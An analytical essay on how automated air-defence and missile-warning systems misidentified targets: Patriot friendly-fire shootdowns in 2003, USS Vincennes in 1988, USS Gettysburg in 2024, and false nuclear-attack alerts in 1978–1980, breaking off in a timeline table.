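Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The board gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different points, but the difference matters because the crew could have radioed the next battery in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the crew as inexperienced, while the board describes them as fully trained. Both could be true if the training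 was poor.

US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion, which the Pentagon published in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

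The Tornado's crew had also followed their procedures. They flew the published speeds and heights for a return to base, but those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries stood or which way they might fire. Another procedure covered aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could not use it because they did not know that theirs had failed.

### The F-16, 25 March

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy air-defence radar and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was killed. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) cites a pilot who said that Patriots had been regularly locking on to friendly aircraft and that nobody in the air knew where the batteries were.

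The filtering had failed both the F-16 pilot and the Patriot crew. Neither could reliably tell the other that they were on the same side. After the Tornado shootdown, a pilot also had good reason to treat a Patriot lock-on as dangerous even if he recognised it, though the Defense Science Board records that this pilot believed the battery was hostile.

### The F/A-18, about a week later

The third incident began with a precaution that Patriot units adopted after the Tornado incident. They kept their launchers in standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

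In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. At battalion headquarters the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

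The interceptor had its own radar seeker for the last part of its flight. By Hawley's account, the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot. In that case, the software sent the interceptor towards a false track and the seeker homed in on the only object there, so the software may never have mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time that they had engaged an aircraft. Most accounts, including his own earlier ones, describe the incident more simply as an F/A-18 misclassified as a ballistic missile.

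According to Ding, false tracks of this kind could arise when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. Their pulses could interfere and produce what looked like the path of a ballistic missile. The details are less certain than the finding of interference, because one of his sources for this account is a paper by the physicist Theodore Postol described in its title as "an informed guess".

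Interference between radars is especially dangerous because it can lead neighbouring batteries to make the same mistake and seem to confirm each other. As an invented example, suppose that one suspicious track in 100 is a real missile, and that a battery reports a missile for 95% of the real missiles and 5% of the other tracks. After one report, the chance that the missile is real is about 16%. A second report from a battery whose errors are independent raises it to 78%, but if the same interference produced both reports, the chance is still 16%. A commander at battalion headquarters would see two matching reports in either case, and could easily act as if the chance were 78%.

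Hawley mentions only one false track. He does not say whether a second battery had reported it or whether matching reports influenced the tactical director. False corroboration is therefore a better explanation for why such an error would be hard to catch than for why the director gave his order.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor. Hawley called this hindsight. Someone who already knew there was no missile could see the evidence, but the director had only seconds to find it.

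### Eighteen per cent of engagements

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the 2003 war: nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Friendly fire therefore made up 18% of engagements. Ding gives 25% (three of 12) because he includes the F-16 incident. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so 18% is the better measure of its mistakes.

The software was still right about nearly every aircraft, with two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The 18% is high because there were so few real targets. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and about four in five of its alarms would have been wrong. The Defense Science Board similarly estimated that, with so many aircraft and 60 Patriot units, the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very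 unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

The Board identified three shortfalls, though it said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. One was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown this many times, and the Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

Its second criticism was that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft lacked the links and software to exchange data routinely and correlate their tracks, although people tended to assume that they did. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone". By this account, the Tornado battery, whose equipment was in transit, was an extreme case of a general problem. Even with the equipment, its operators would have seen less of the airspace than the phrase "combined air defence" suggests.

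The Board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but no such attack came. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### The Army laboratory's investigation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the response. His team read the documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate it.

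Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) sums up their findings under two headings. The first is undisciplined automation, in which designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to the operators. Patriot's operators had to monitor the software and overrule it when it was wrong, which few people can do reliably. The second is automation misuse, especially automation bias, which the Army encouraged by instructing operators to trust the system.

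Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified its targets. Hawley reports that the developers never fully fixed the problem and that operator training did not cover it. The developers had assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could. The crews believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

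Crews practised set routines until they could perform them without thinking, which left them unprepared for situations the routines did not cover. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Its board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

Hawley also criticises his own profession, human factors. The Army's human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for about twenty years, largely by examining controls and displays and giving users questionnaires. As the software took over more of the work, the operators' job became supervision, but the assessments hardly changed. When tests revealed human errors, officials often set them aside as training problems to be solved later, and most were never addressed. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble if the Army kept relying on automatic mode, and a specialist from the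 2003 inquiry later told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

The team avoided blaming the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do. It believed that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever mode is selected, because nobody in the control station can question its decisions.

### Three explanations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack between them. Tight coupling requires central control, because a small mishap can spread before anyone on the spot responds, but complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot may understand what is happening. No organisation can fully provide both.

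Hawley focuses mainly on training and unexamined trust. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, looks further back, to how the Army bought its software. Military software is usually developed in a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and operators try the result only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so known faults remain and operators have to work around them.

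Perrow's theory fits the 1991 failure at Dhahran badly. Every step from the rounding to the empty gate was predictable by arithmetic, and the Army had a measurement of the problem and a correction before the attack. The failure does match his theory in one way, because it involved a hidden connection between parts that seemed unrelated. The operators had no indication that the time since the last restart affected where the radar searched for its target.

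Better operator training would not have helped much either, unless it had included an instruction to restart the system every few hours. Hawley's broader complaint about unexamined trust applies instead to the officials who assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to cause a problem.

Ding uses Dhahran as an example of the gap between developers and users. Patriot's designers had planned for it to run for a few hours at a time, but users ran it for days. He also argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure. This is hard to accept, because two weeks before the attack the project office had the figures it needed to work out the 20-hour limit, and a message telling crews to restart the system twice a day would have kept the gate on target without new software.

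The wartime software work did not much resemble waterfall development, either. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and took five days to get from the Israeli data to a released correction. The procurement process may explain why the fault existed in 1991, but the fault remained in place on 25 February because the warning was vague and the correction was delivered slowly.

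The 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 is the strongest case for Perrow's argument. Interference produced a false track, a precaution adopted after the previous accident changed the effect of an ordinary order, and an interceptor with its own seeker found an aircraft that nobody had targeted. Any one of these might have been harmless on its own. Ding accepts that the false tracks would have been difficult to discover during development.

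Ding argues that the Tornado shootdown was different, because tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. This is a strong reason not to call the classification error a surprise. But the accident also required an undetected transponder fault, missing codes and a communications set in transit, and their combination is closer to Perrow's idea than Ding allows. Hawley describes the 2003 shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense and regards training as a way to make them rarer.

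How much training could have helped depends on how much time and information the operators had. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the risk substantially, given how little they had of either. The RAF board's findings favour Hawley on the Tornado, since a crew with a minute to spare and practice in recognising false alarms might have waited for the track to change. If crews had less than ten seconds, as Hawley himself says, Ding's doubt is much more persuasive. In the F/A-18 case, a director who had drilled with launchers in standby and software in automatic would have known what his order would do.

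Ding supports his own theory with known faults that survived into service. In 1985 Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, won a contract to modernise the software, and the work followed the waterfall pattern. Hawley told Ding about an early control interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Earlier contact with operators might also have addressed the RAF board's first criticism, by leading to missile descriptions that a unit could adapt to the enemy it faced.

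Procurement explains less about the failed power supply in a British transponder, the shipment of the communications equipment or the siting of batteries near a return route. McCarthy's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), supervised by Nancy Leveson of the 1986 software experiment, can include all of these because it treats the Tornado's loss as a failure of control across several organisations. It holds that an accident can happen without any component breaking, when the people or software in control have a wrong model of what they are controlling. Both the Tornado battery and the director in the F/A-18 case had such a model. This approach is broad enough to fit almost any accident, so it is more useful for finding things to repair than for deciding between the explanations of Perrow, Hawley and Ding.

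### The repairs

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to approve each engagement. It replaced the practice of holding launchers in standby, which had contributed to the tactical director's mistake. The Army also began teaching operators to question the software's classifications, but did not make their training much longer.

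New Patriot software tested in 2006 was written to correct many of the faults seen in 2003, and the Army had added a larger command post to give commanders a better picture of the situation. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too frequent, along with dropped tracks, wrongly correlated tracks and lost network connections. The crews had again completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test could not show which problems came from the software and which from the crews. The request to release the software for use mostly omitted the human errors.

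## Aegis warships: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no connection to the wider picture of the airspace, but the crew of an Aegis warship has several. Aegis is the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, and it combines the ship's own radar data with reports from other ships and aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter that was about to land on its carrier. The two airmen ejected and survived.

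### How several sensors become one track

An Aegis ship's main radar, the SPY-1, steers its beams electronically from four fixed panels, so it can search the sky and follow many objects at once. The software gives each track a number.

A program called Command and Decision then tries to identify each track. Each IFF reply comes with a code and a position, and the software attaches it to a track near that position. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode 3 codes, while Mode 2 is for military use. Mode 5 is the encrypted successor to Mode 4, which performed poorly in Iraq.

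Link 16, a data link that American ships and aircraft share, also supplies identities. Each aircraft on the network works out its own position and broadcasts it with its identity in a message called PPLI (precise participant location and identification). Ships also use the link to exchange finished tracks. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) instead passes raw radar measurements between ships, so each ship can compute a track from the combined measurements, even for an object that its own radar cannot detect. Vincennes had neither system in 1988, and its group exchanged tracks over an older link, Link 11.

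All of this depends on track correlation. Suppose that two ships each measure position with a standard error of σ = 0.3 nautical miles in each direction. Their reports on a single aircraft will then lie more than a distance *r* apart with probability

*P* = exp(−*r*² / 4σ²)

To join 99% of the pairs of reports that come from the same aircraft, the software must accept reports up to about 1.3 miles apart. Reports from two jets flying a mile apart will usually pass that test too. Speed, heading, height and IFF codes help tell the jets apart. If the software joins them anyway, one disappears from the display and the other may get its label.

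When the software joins two tracks, it keeps one of their numbers and releases the other for later use.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 a.m. Iranian time, 27 minutes late. Vincennes detected it almost immediately. The cruiser was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and its crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. About seven minutes after detecting the airliner, Vincennes fired two missiles, which hit it at about 13,500 feet.

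Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military investigation, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, conducted its own. Fogarty's team could compare the crew's memories with data the ship's computers recorded. The recordings showed an ordinary commercial flight climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and replying to IFF queries with Mode 3 code 6760.

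Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was also tracking it, under number 4131. The software correctly matched both tracks to one aircraft and kept the frigate's number. From then on the airliner appeared as 4131 on Vincennes's screens, and anyone who had learned it as 4474 had to notice the change.

The released number then went to another aircraft. In *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (2001), Fisher and Kingma describe the new 4474 as a descending military aircraft far from the scene. A crew member who asked about 4474 after the change would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. They consider this a likely source of the crew's belief that the airliner was diving towards the ship. Fogarty attributed that belief to stress, as described below.

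This correlation error is unusual because the software matched the tracks correctly. The people in the room were using the track number to identify the aircraft, and the software changed it without making sure they knew.

### An IFF reply from the wrong aircraft

Early in the flight, the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's recordings contained no Mode 2 reply from the airliner.

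Fogarty attributed the Mode 2 reply to a misplaced gate. To query an aircraft, the operator moved a small gate over its position, and the equipment displayed replies from inside the gate. The gate did not follow the aircraft, and the operator left it near Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 knots would travel 7.5 nautical miles in that time. The reply probably came from a military aircraft at or near the airfield.

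The gate on Vincennes stayed still while the target moved, and it picked up a genuine reply. The readout showed the operator the reply's code but not the gate's position, which he had to remember. That made the reply much more misleading than the empty gate at Dhahran three years later, where a clock error moved Patriot's gate away from a real missile.

The report of an F-14 then spread by voice. Each person who repeated it seemed to add support, though all were relying on one reading.

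### Climbing or descending

The crew's reports in the last minute or so differed sharply from the ship's own data:

| | Recorded by the ship | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height | about 12,000 feet | about 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | climbing | descending |
| Speed | about 380 knots | about 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode 3 | Mode 2, taken to mean an F-14 |

The large screens in front of the captain showed each track's position and heading, but not its altitude. To find the current altitude, an operator had to select the track and read a number from a small display beside the console. The display did not show whether it was rising or falling, so the operator had to remember an earlier reading and subtract.

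The airliner climbed at an average of roughly 1,800 feet a minute, or 300 feet every ten seconds. Subtracting one altitude reading from the next to detect the climb is easy in a quiet room but much harder during a gun battle, with several voices on the headset and other tracks to check between readings. The small display also listed the aircraft's range, which was falling as the height rose, so an operator who confused the two figures would have thought the aircraft was descending.

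### The official view of Vincennes

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his computers. Fogarty put more weight on stress and expectation. After the crew heard that the aircraft was an F-14, the sailor who relayed its height and speed appears to have unconsciously distorted the readings to fit an attack. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment".

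This is close to the opposite of automation bias, because the automated layers correctly showed the aircraft climbing and the captain acted on an incorrect spoken summary of that data.

There is good evidence for the official view. Some of the crew remembered the aircraft climbing, and one officer suggested aloud that it might be a commercial flight. The captain of USS Sides, a less sophisticated ship, watched the same track and judged it no threat. His judgment fits the stress explanation, because he was not in a gun battle.

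Even if the system worked as designed, its design made the crew's errors more likely. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, the gate did not follow its target, and the track number changed with too little warning. The investigators accepted part of this, since they recommended changes to the displays and to the way operators queried aircraft. Stress explains why the crew made mistakes better than it explains which mistakes they made.

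Vincennes sent most of its warnings to flight 655 on a military distress frequency that airliners cannot receive. ICAO judged that only one of its warnings on the civil distress frequency was clear enough for the pilots to recognise at once that it was meant for them. American warships in the area also could not listen to ordinary air traffic control channels, where they would have heard flight 655 talking to controllers. Those conversations would have given Vincennes evidence from outside its own chain of sensors.

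From the time he first saw the aircraft as a possible threat, the captain had about three minutes and forty seconds to decide.

### Gettysburg and the returning jets

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew had expected.

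According to Air Force Times, Gettysburg fired the two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, about 2:25 a.m. on the 22nd in Yemen. The first destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the jet's crew watched the missile rise, assumed it was chasing a drone, and then saw it turn towards them.

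The second missile headed for a jet that had recently taken fuel from the first jet. Its pilot accelerated and held off ejecting for one more second. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. Gettysburg's team also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, along with three others from the same deployment. It was the most heavily redacted of the four, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The published passages still describe in some detail how the identification layers failed.

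### What had gone wrong with the layers

The team in the ship's combat information center, where the crew tracks and fights air threats, saw the returning jets as "unknown" and took them for cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets returned during a watch change and while a helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, which required the crew to reduce the SPY-1 radar's coverage. It also lists malfunctions at the time in the ship's IFF and in the radar of the E-2D, the carrier's airborne warning aircraft.

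Crew members told investigators that the IFF had failed often and in several ways. TWZ quotes the report's list, which includes "stale IFF video", Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and IFF replies that did not correlate with CEC.

Each of these faults hides a friendly aircraft differently. Stale video leaves old replies on the screen. For a jet flying at 250 knots, a reply that is one minute old marks a position more than four nautical miles behind the jet, which appears to have no reply. If the Mode 5 display is missing, the aircraft answers the query correctly but the operator does not see the answer. If the IFF does not correlate with CEC, a reply may reach the ship without joining the shared track. Replies from the right aircraft could therefore fail to attach to any track on Gettysburg, whereas on Vincennes an IFF reply was attributed to the wrong aircraft.

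Link 16 should have given the ship a second way to identify the jets. Investigators found that its performance had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. That night it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Zulu, according to Air Force Times. The outage ended more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot explain by itself why the jets had no friendly label at 11:25. The report also lists a problem with PPLI among the ship's deficiencies. PPLI messages are the ones in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. This problem fits the timing better, since a link can be running while one type of message fails to get through.

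| Layer | What it should have supplied | Reported condition |
|---|---|---|
| SPY-1 radar | Position, speed and height | Coverage reduced until shortly before the shots |
| IFF | Coded proof of a friendly aircraft | Intermittent: stale, missing or unattached replies |
| Link 16 | Aircraft's own position and identity | Repeated losses, and a fault with position messages |
| CEC | Track built from several ships' radars | IFF replies not matching; whether CEC was down is disputed |
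| E-2D aircraft | Independent radar view from above | Radar fault |

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over as the jets returned were unaware of the IFF malfunction. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Yet other crew members had described frequent IFF trouble, so some people on the ship knew about the faults, but those who needed to know did not.

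One reason may be that the ship's identification systems broke down often. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives a second-hand figure, taken from an account of the report, of 11 breakdowns a day on average, or nearly three in a six-hour watch. If the figure is right, the crew could hardly treat each breakdown as unusual, and what one watch told the next might soon be out of date.

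### What a missing reply is worth

The operators had to interpret the lack of a reply. How much this proved depended on whether their equipment would have shown a reply if there had been one.

Suppose that 5% of the unknown contacts near the carrier are missiles and the rest are friendly jets. Missiles never reply to IFF or send a Link 16 position. Suppose also, for now, that the two systems fail independently. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that a contact is a missile when these signals are missing.

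| Share of friendly jets that each system shows | No IFF reply | No IFF reply and no Link 16 position |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 72% | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

The contact looks the same on the screen in every row. A team that believes it is in the first row when it is in the second will feel 99% sure of something that has a 17% chance of being true. If a single software fault blocks both signals, the second missing signal adds no evidence and the chance stays at 10%. The Tornado's attackers had also counted a missing reply twice, but the broken part was in the aircraft, whereas much of the trouble on Gettysburg was in the equipment the crew was using to judge aircraft.

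The rules in force made the absence more dangerous. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that ships under attack are charged with killing anything "not positively identified as friendly". The rule makes sense against cruise missiles, which leave crews little time to decide, but under it a fault in the identification layers turns friendly aircraft into targets.

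Eyer describes one further safeguard. Before a shot, the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query, and the missile system will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. This check also depends on the IFF, so it could not block the launch if Mode 5 replies were not getting through.

### Friendly on another screen

Some of the strike group still had information identifying the jets as friendly. Air Force Times reports that at 11:25 the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

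The group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to TWZ, people aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop. Gettysburg's observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would have made any unknown contact look more like a missile.

A shared picture is supposed to look the same on every screen. If one screen shows a friend and another shows a missile, some layer between them has failed. The disagreement is valuable evidence, but someone has to compare the two screens to notice it. The legal officer was not part of the chain that identified targets, and the people in that chain got no automatic notice that another display disagreed with theirs.

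### Was a correct identification lost in the computer?

Eyer published his account by February 2025, ten months before the Navy released its findings, and did not name his sources. He makes two claims that would change the explanation of the mistake. He says that CEC was down that night and the ship had not reported it, and argues that the mistake could not have happened with CEC working. He also says that an operator correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to send the identification, but that the message got stuck in the computer and the operator did not follow up by voice.

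He also writes that another operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the aircraft before the helicopter landed. After the landing, the radar detected the jet again and the crew labelled it a missile. If his account is right, the ship had a correct label for the jet but lost it when the track broke, because nothing connected the new track to the old one.

The published findings settle neither of the two main claims. IFF replies that failed to correlate with CEC suggest that CEC was running at least some of the time, but the complaint covers the whole deployment, not only that night. Business Insider reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment, with problems in identification and shared tracking, but a badly degraded system could still have been running.

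Eyer's wider explanation has more support. He said that Command and Decision had arrived on the ship with undisclosed faults that could delay PPLI, Mode 5 and electronic warfare reports. The investigation later described problems with the first two, and a Navy official confirmed that the IFF fault involved software. This makes Eyer credible on the general condition of the system, but it doesn't establish what happened to one operator's message.

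Eyer also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all. Gettysburg's screens would have looked the same whether the jet was not transmitting or a message was stuck in the ship's own computer. Only a record of what each layer received and passed on could show which had happened.

### The captain, the training and the software

The investigation blamed Gettysburg's captain most. It found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*). It also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. He gave up command in January 2025, at what The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour.

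The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means subordinates and colleagues speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. The summary doesn't mention any equipment fault.

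There is a strong case for blaming training. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing of the strike or how the aircraft would return. This outside knowledge might have made up for a broken IFF. Investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shots.

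On the day of the release, however, Navy officials discussed software with reporters. One said the interoperability problem with IFF was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Officials also described 15 new training initiatives. The $55 million went on Aegis problems across a fleet in which more than 30 ships had seen sustained combat, so it does not show how much software contributed to this shootdown. But the spending is hard to reconcile with The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed, unless "mechanical" excludes software.

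The faults explain why the jets appeared as unknown, but the ship fired at unknown contacts on the approach to its own carrier because the captain decided to fire and others failed to challenge the decision. In his reading of the report for Task & Purpose, Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, says that deficient identification equipment could cause a misidentification and that a better-prepared crew could have stopped the engagement.

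The dispute is over what the captain could have known. The investigators reasoned that he could understand and mitigate both the equipment problems and his crew's lack of proficiency. This is reasonable for the frequent, visible IFF failures, since a captain can order extra voice checks when a system is unreliable. It is less reasonable for faults in how the software handled messages internally, especially if Eyer is right that nobody had disclosed them. The investigators also accepted that some of the captain's constraints were beyond his control. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed to assess the total risk the group had built up.

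### Seeing the condition of the layers

Both crews had a picture of the sky but very little information about how the ship had produced it. The equipment on Vincennes worked, but the crew could easily lose track of where the IFF gate was and which track number now belonged to which aircraft. On Gettysburg, parts of the equipment had failed, and the watch team did not know which parts.

Some of that information would be easy to display. A track could show the age of its last IFF reply and the position the reply came from, which would have exposed both the misplaced gate of 1988 and the stale video of 2024. When a track number changed, the old number could stay on the screen beside the new one for a minute or two. An arrow could show whether an aircraft was climbing. Each addition would take up space and attention on a crowded display, but the computer already has the data.

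Intermittent faults are harder to detect, because the equipment may pass a test and fail ten minutes later. Software could check the IFF continuously by counting how many of the strike group's own aircraft it shows. If ten are flying and a working IFF shows each with 98% probability, the chance that five or more will be missing at once is less than one in a million. If that many were missing, the software could warn the crew that the IFF had probably failed, before anybody used a missing reply as a reason to fire.

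The check needs a correct list of which aircraft are in the air, taken from a flight plan or a voice report rather than from the IFF itself. Gettysburg's watch team thought all the friendly aircraft were back on deck, so by their count none was missing.

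## False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 1983

American officers who received false warnings of a Soviet nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980 could check them against data that some warning sensors sent straight to their command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. They were better placed than Gettysburg's watch team, which had little outside its own failing equipment to check a contact against. A Soviet officer who received a false warning of an American attack in 1983 could check it against only the satellites that had raised the alarm and, some minutes later, ground radar. In all three years, people judged the warnings false before anyone launched a weapon.

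### Two routes to a command post

The American system used infrared satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile afterwards. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this an important cross-check in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Something that imitates a rocket's heat is unlikely to imitate its radar echo as well.

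Four command posts received the warnings: NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's reserve post in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which scanned for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other posts. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon therefore had two separate displays of any submarine attack.

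A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine would take less. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up natural events that looked like one. Duty officers discussed doubtful data in "missile display conferences". They held 78 about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, and there were four in the same 18 months. No warning had ever reached the last step, which would include the president.

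### Exercise data on the live displays

On 9 November 1979, all four command posts displayed warnings of a massive Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes a realistic attack pattern aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

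The apparent attack was a test scenario. NORAD was still developing its 427M computer system and tested software on the same machines that processed real warnings. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the scenario had inadvertently entered the live computers. The later layers then correctly processed the simulated missiles and sent the results to every post. The four displays matched because of this common-cause error, so their agreement was not additional evidence of an attack.

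Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation software was there for a test and nobody could explain why its data moved to the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". In March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure.

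The false data had entered downstream of the sensors, so the sensors' reports still showed no attack. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, officials dismissed the warning after about six minutes without confirmation from the satellites. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. They also said NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and been refused for lack of funds.

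A Soviet radar unit had made a similar mistake in January 1978. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the unit's commander ran the operational computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff in Moscow, and an army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

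The best-known story about the American alert is doubtful. In his memoirs Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a call to Odom at 4 a.m. on 3 October, five weeks before the alert, about a supposed submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Gates's story may combine the two events.

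### Twos among the zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles.

A small computer called a multiplexer turned the main computer's results into messages. In 1980 a chip in it began to replace some of the zeros in these messages with 2s, at random and differently for each command post. In ASCII, a common character code, 0 (0110000) and 2 (0110010) differ by one bit. If the multiplexer used a similar code, one wrong bit was enough to change a count of zero missiles to 200.

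The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody acted on it, but NORAD began an investigation. The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June and lasted much longer. The timeline below comes from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after first false display | Event |
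|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, attributed to the northern early-warning radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 |
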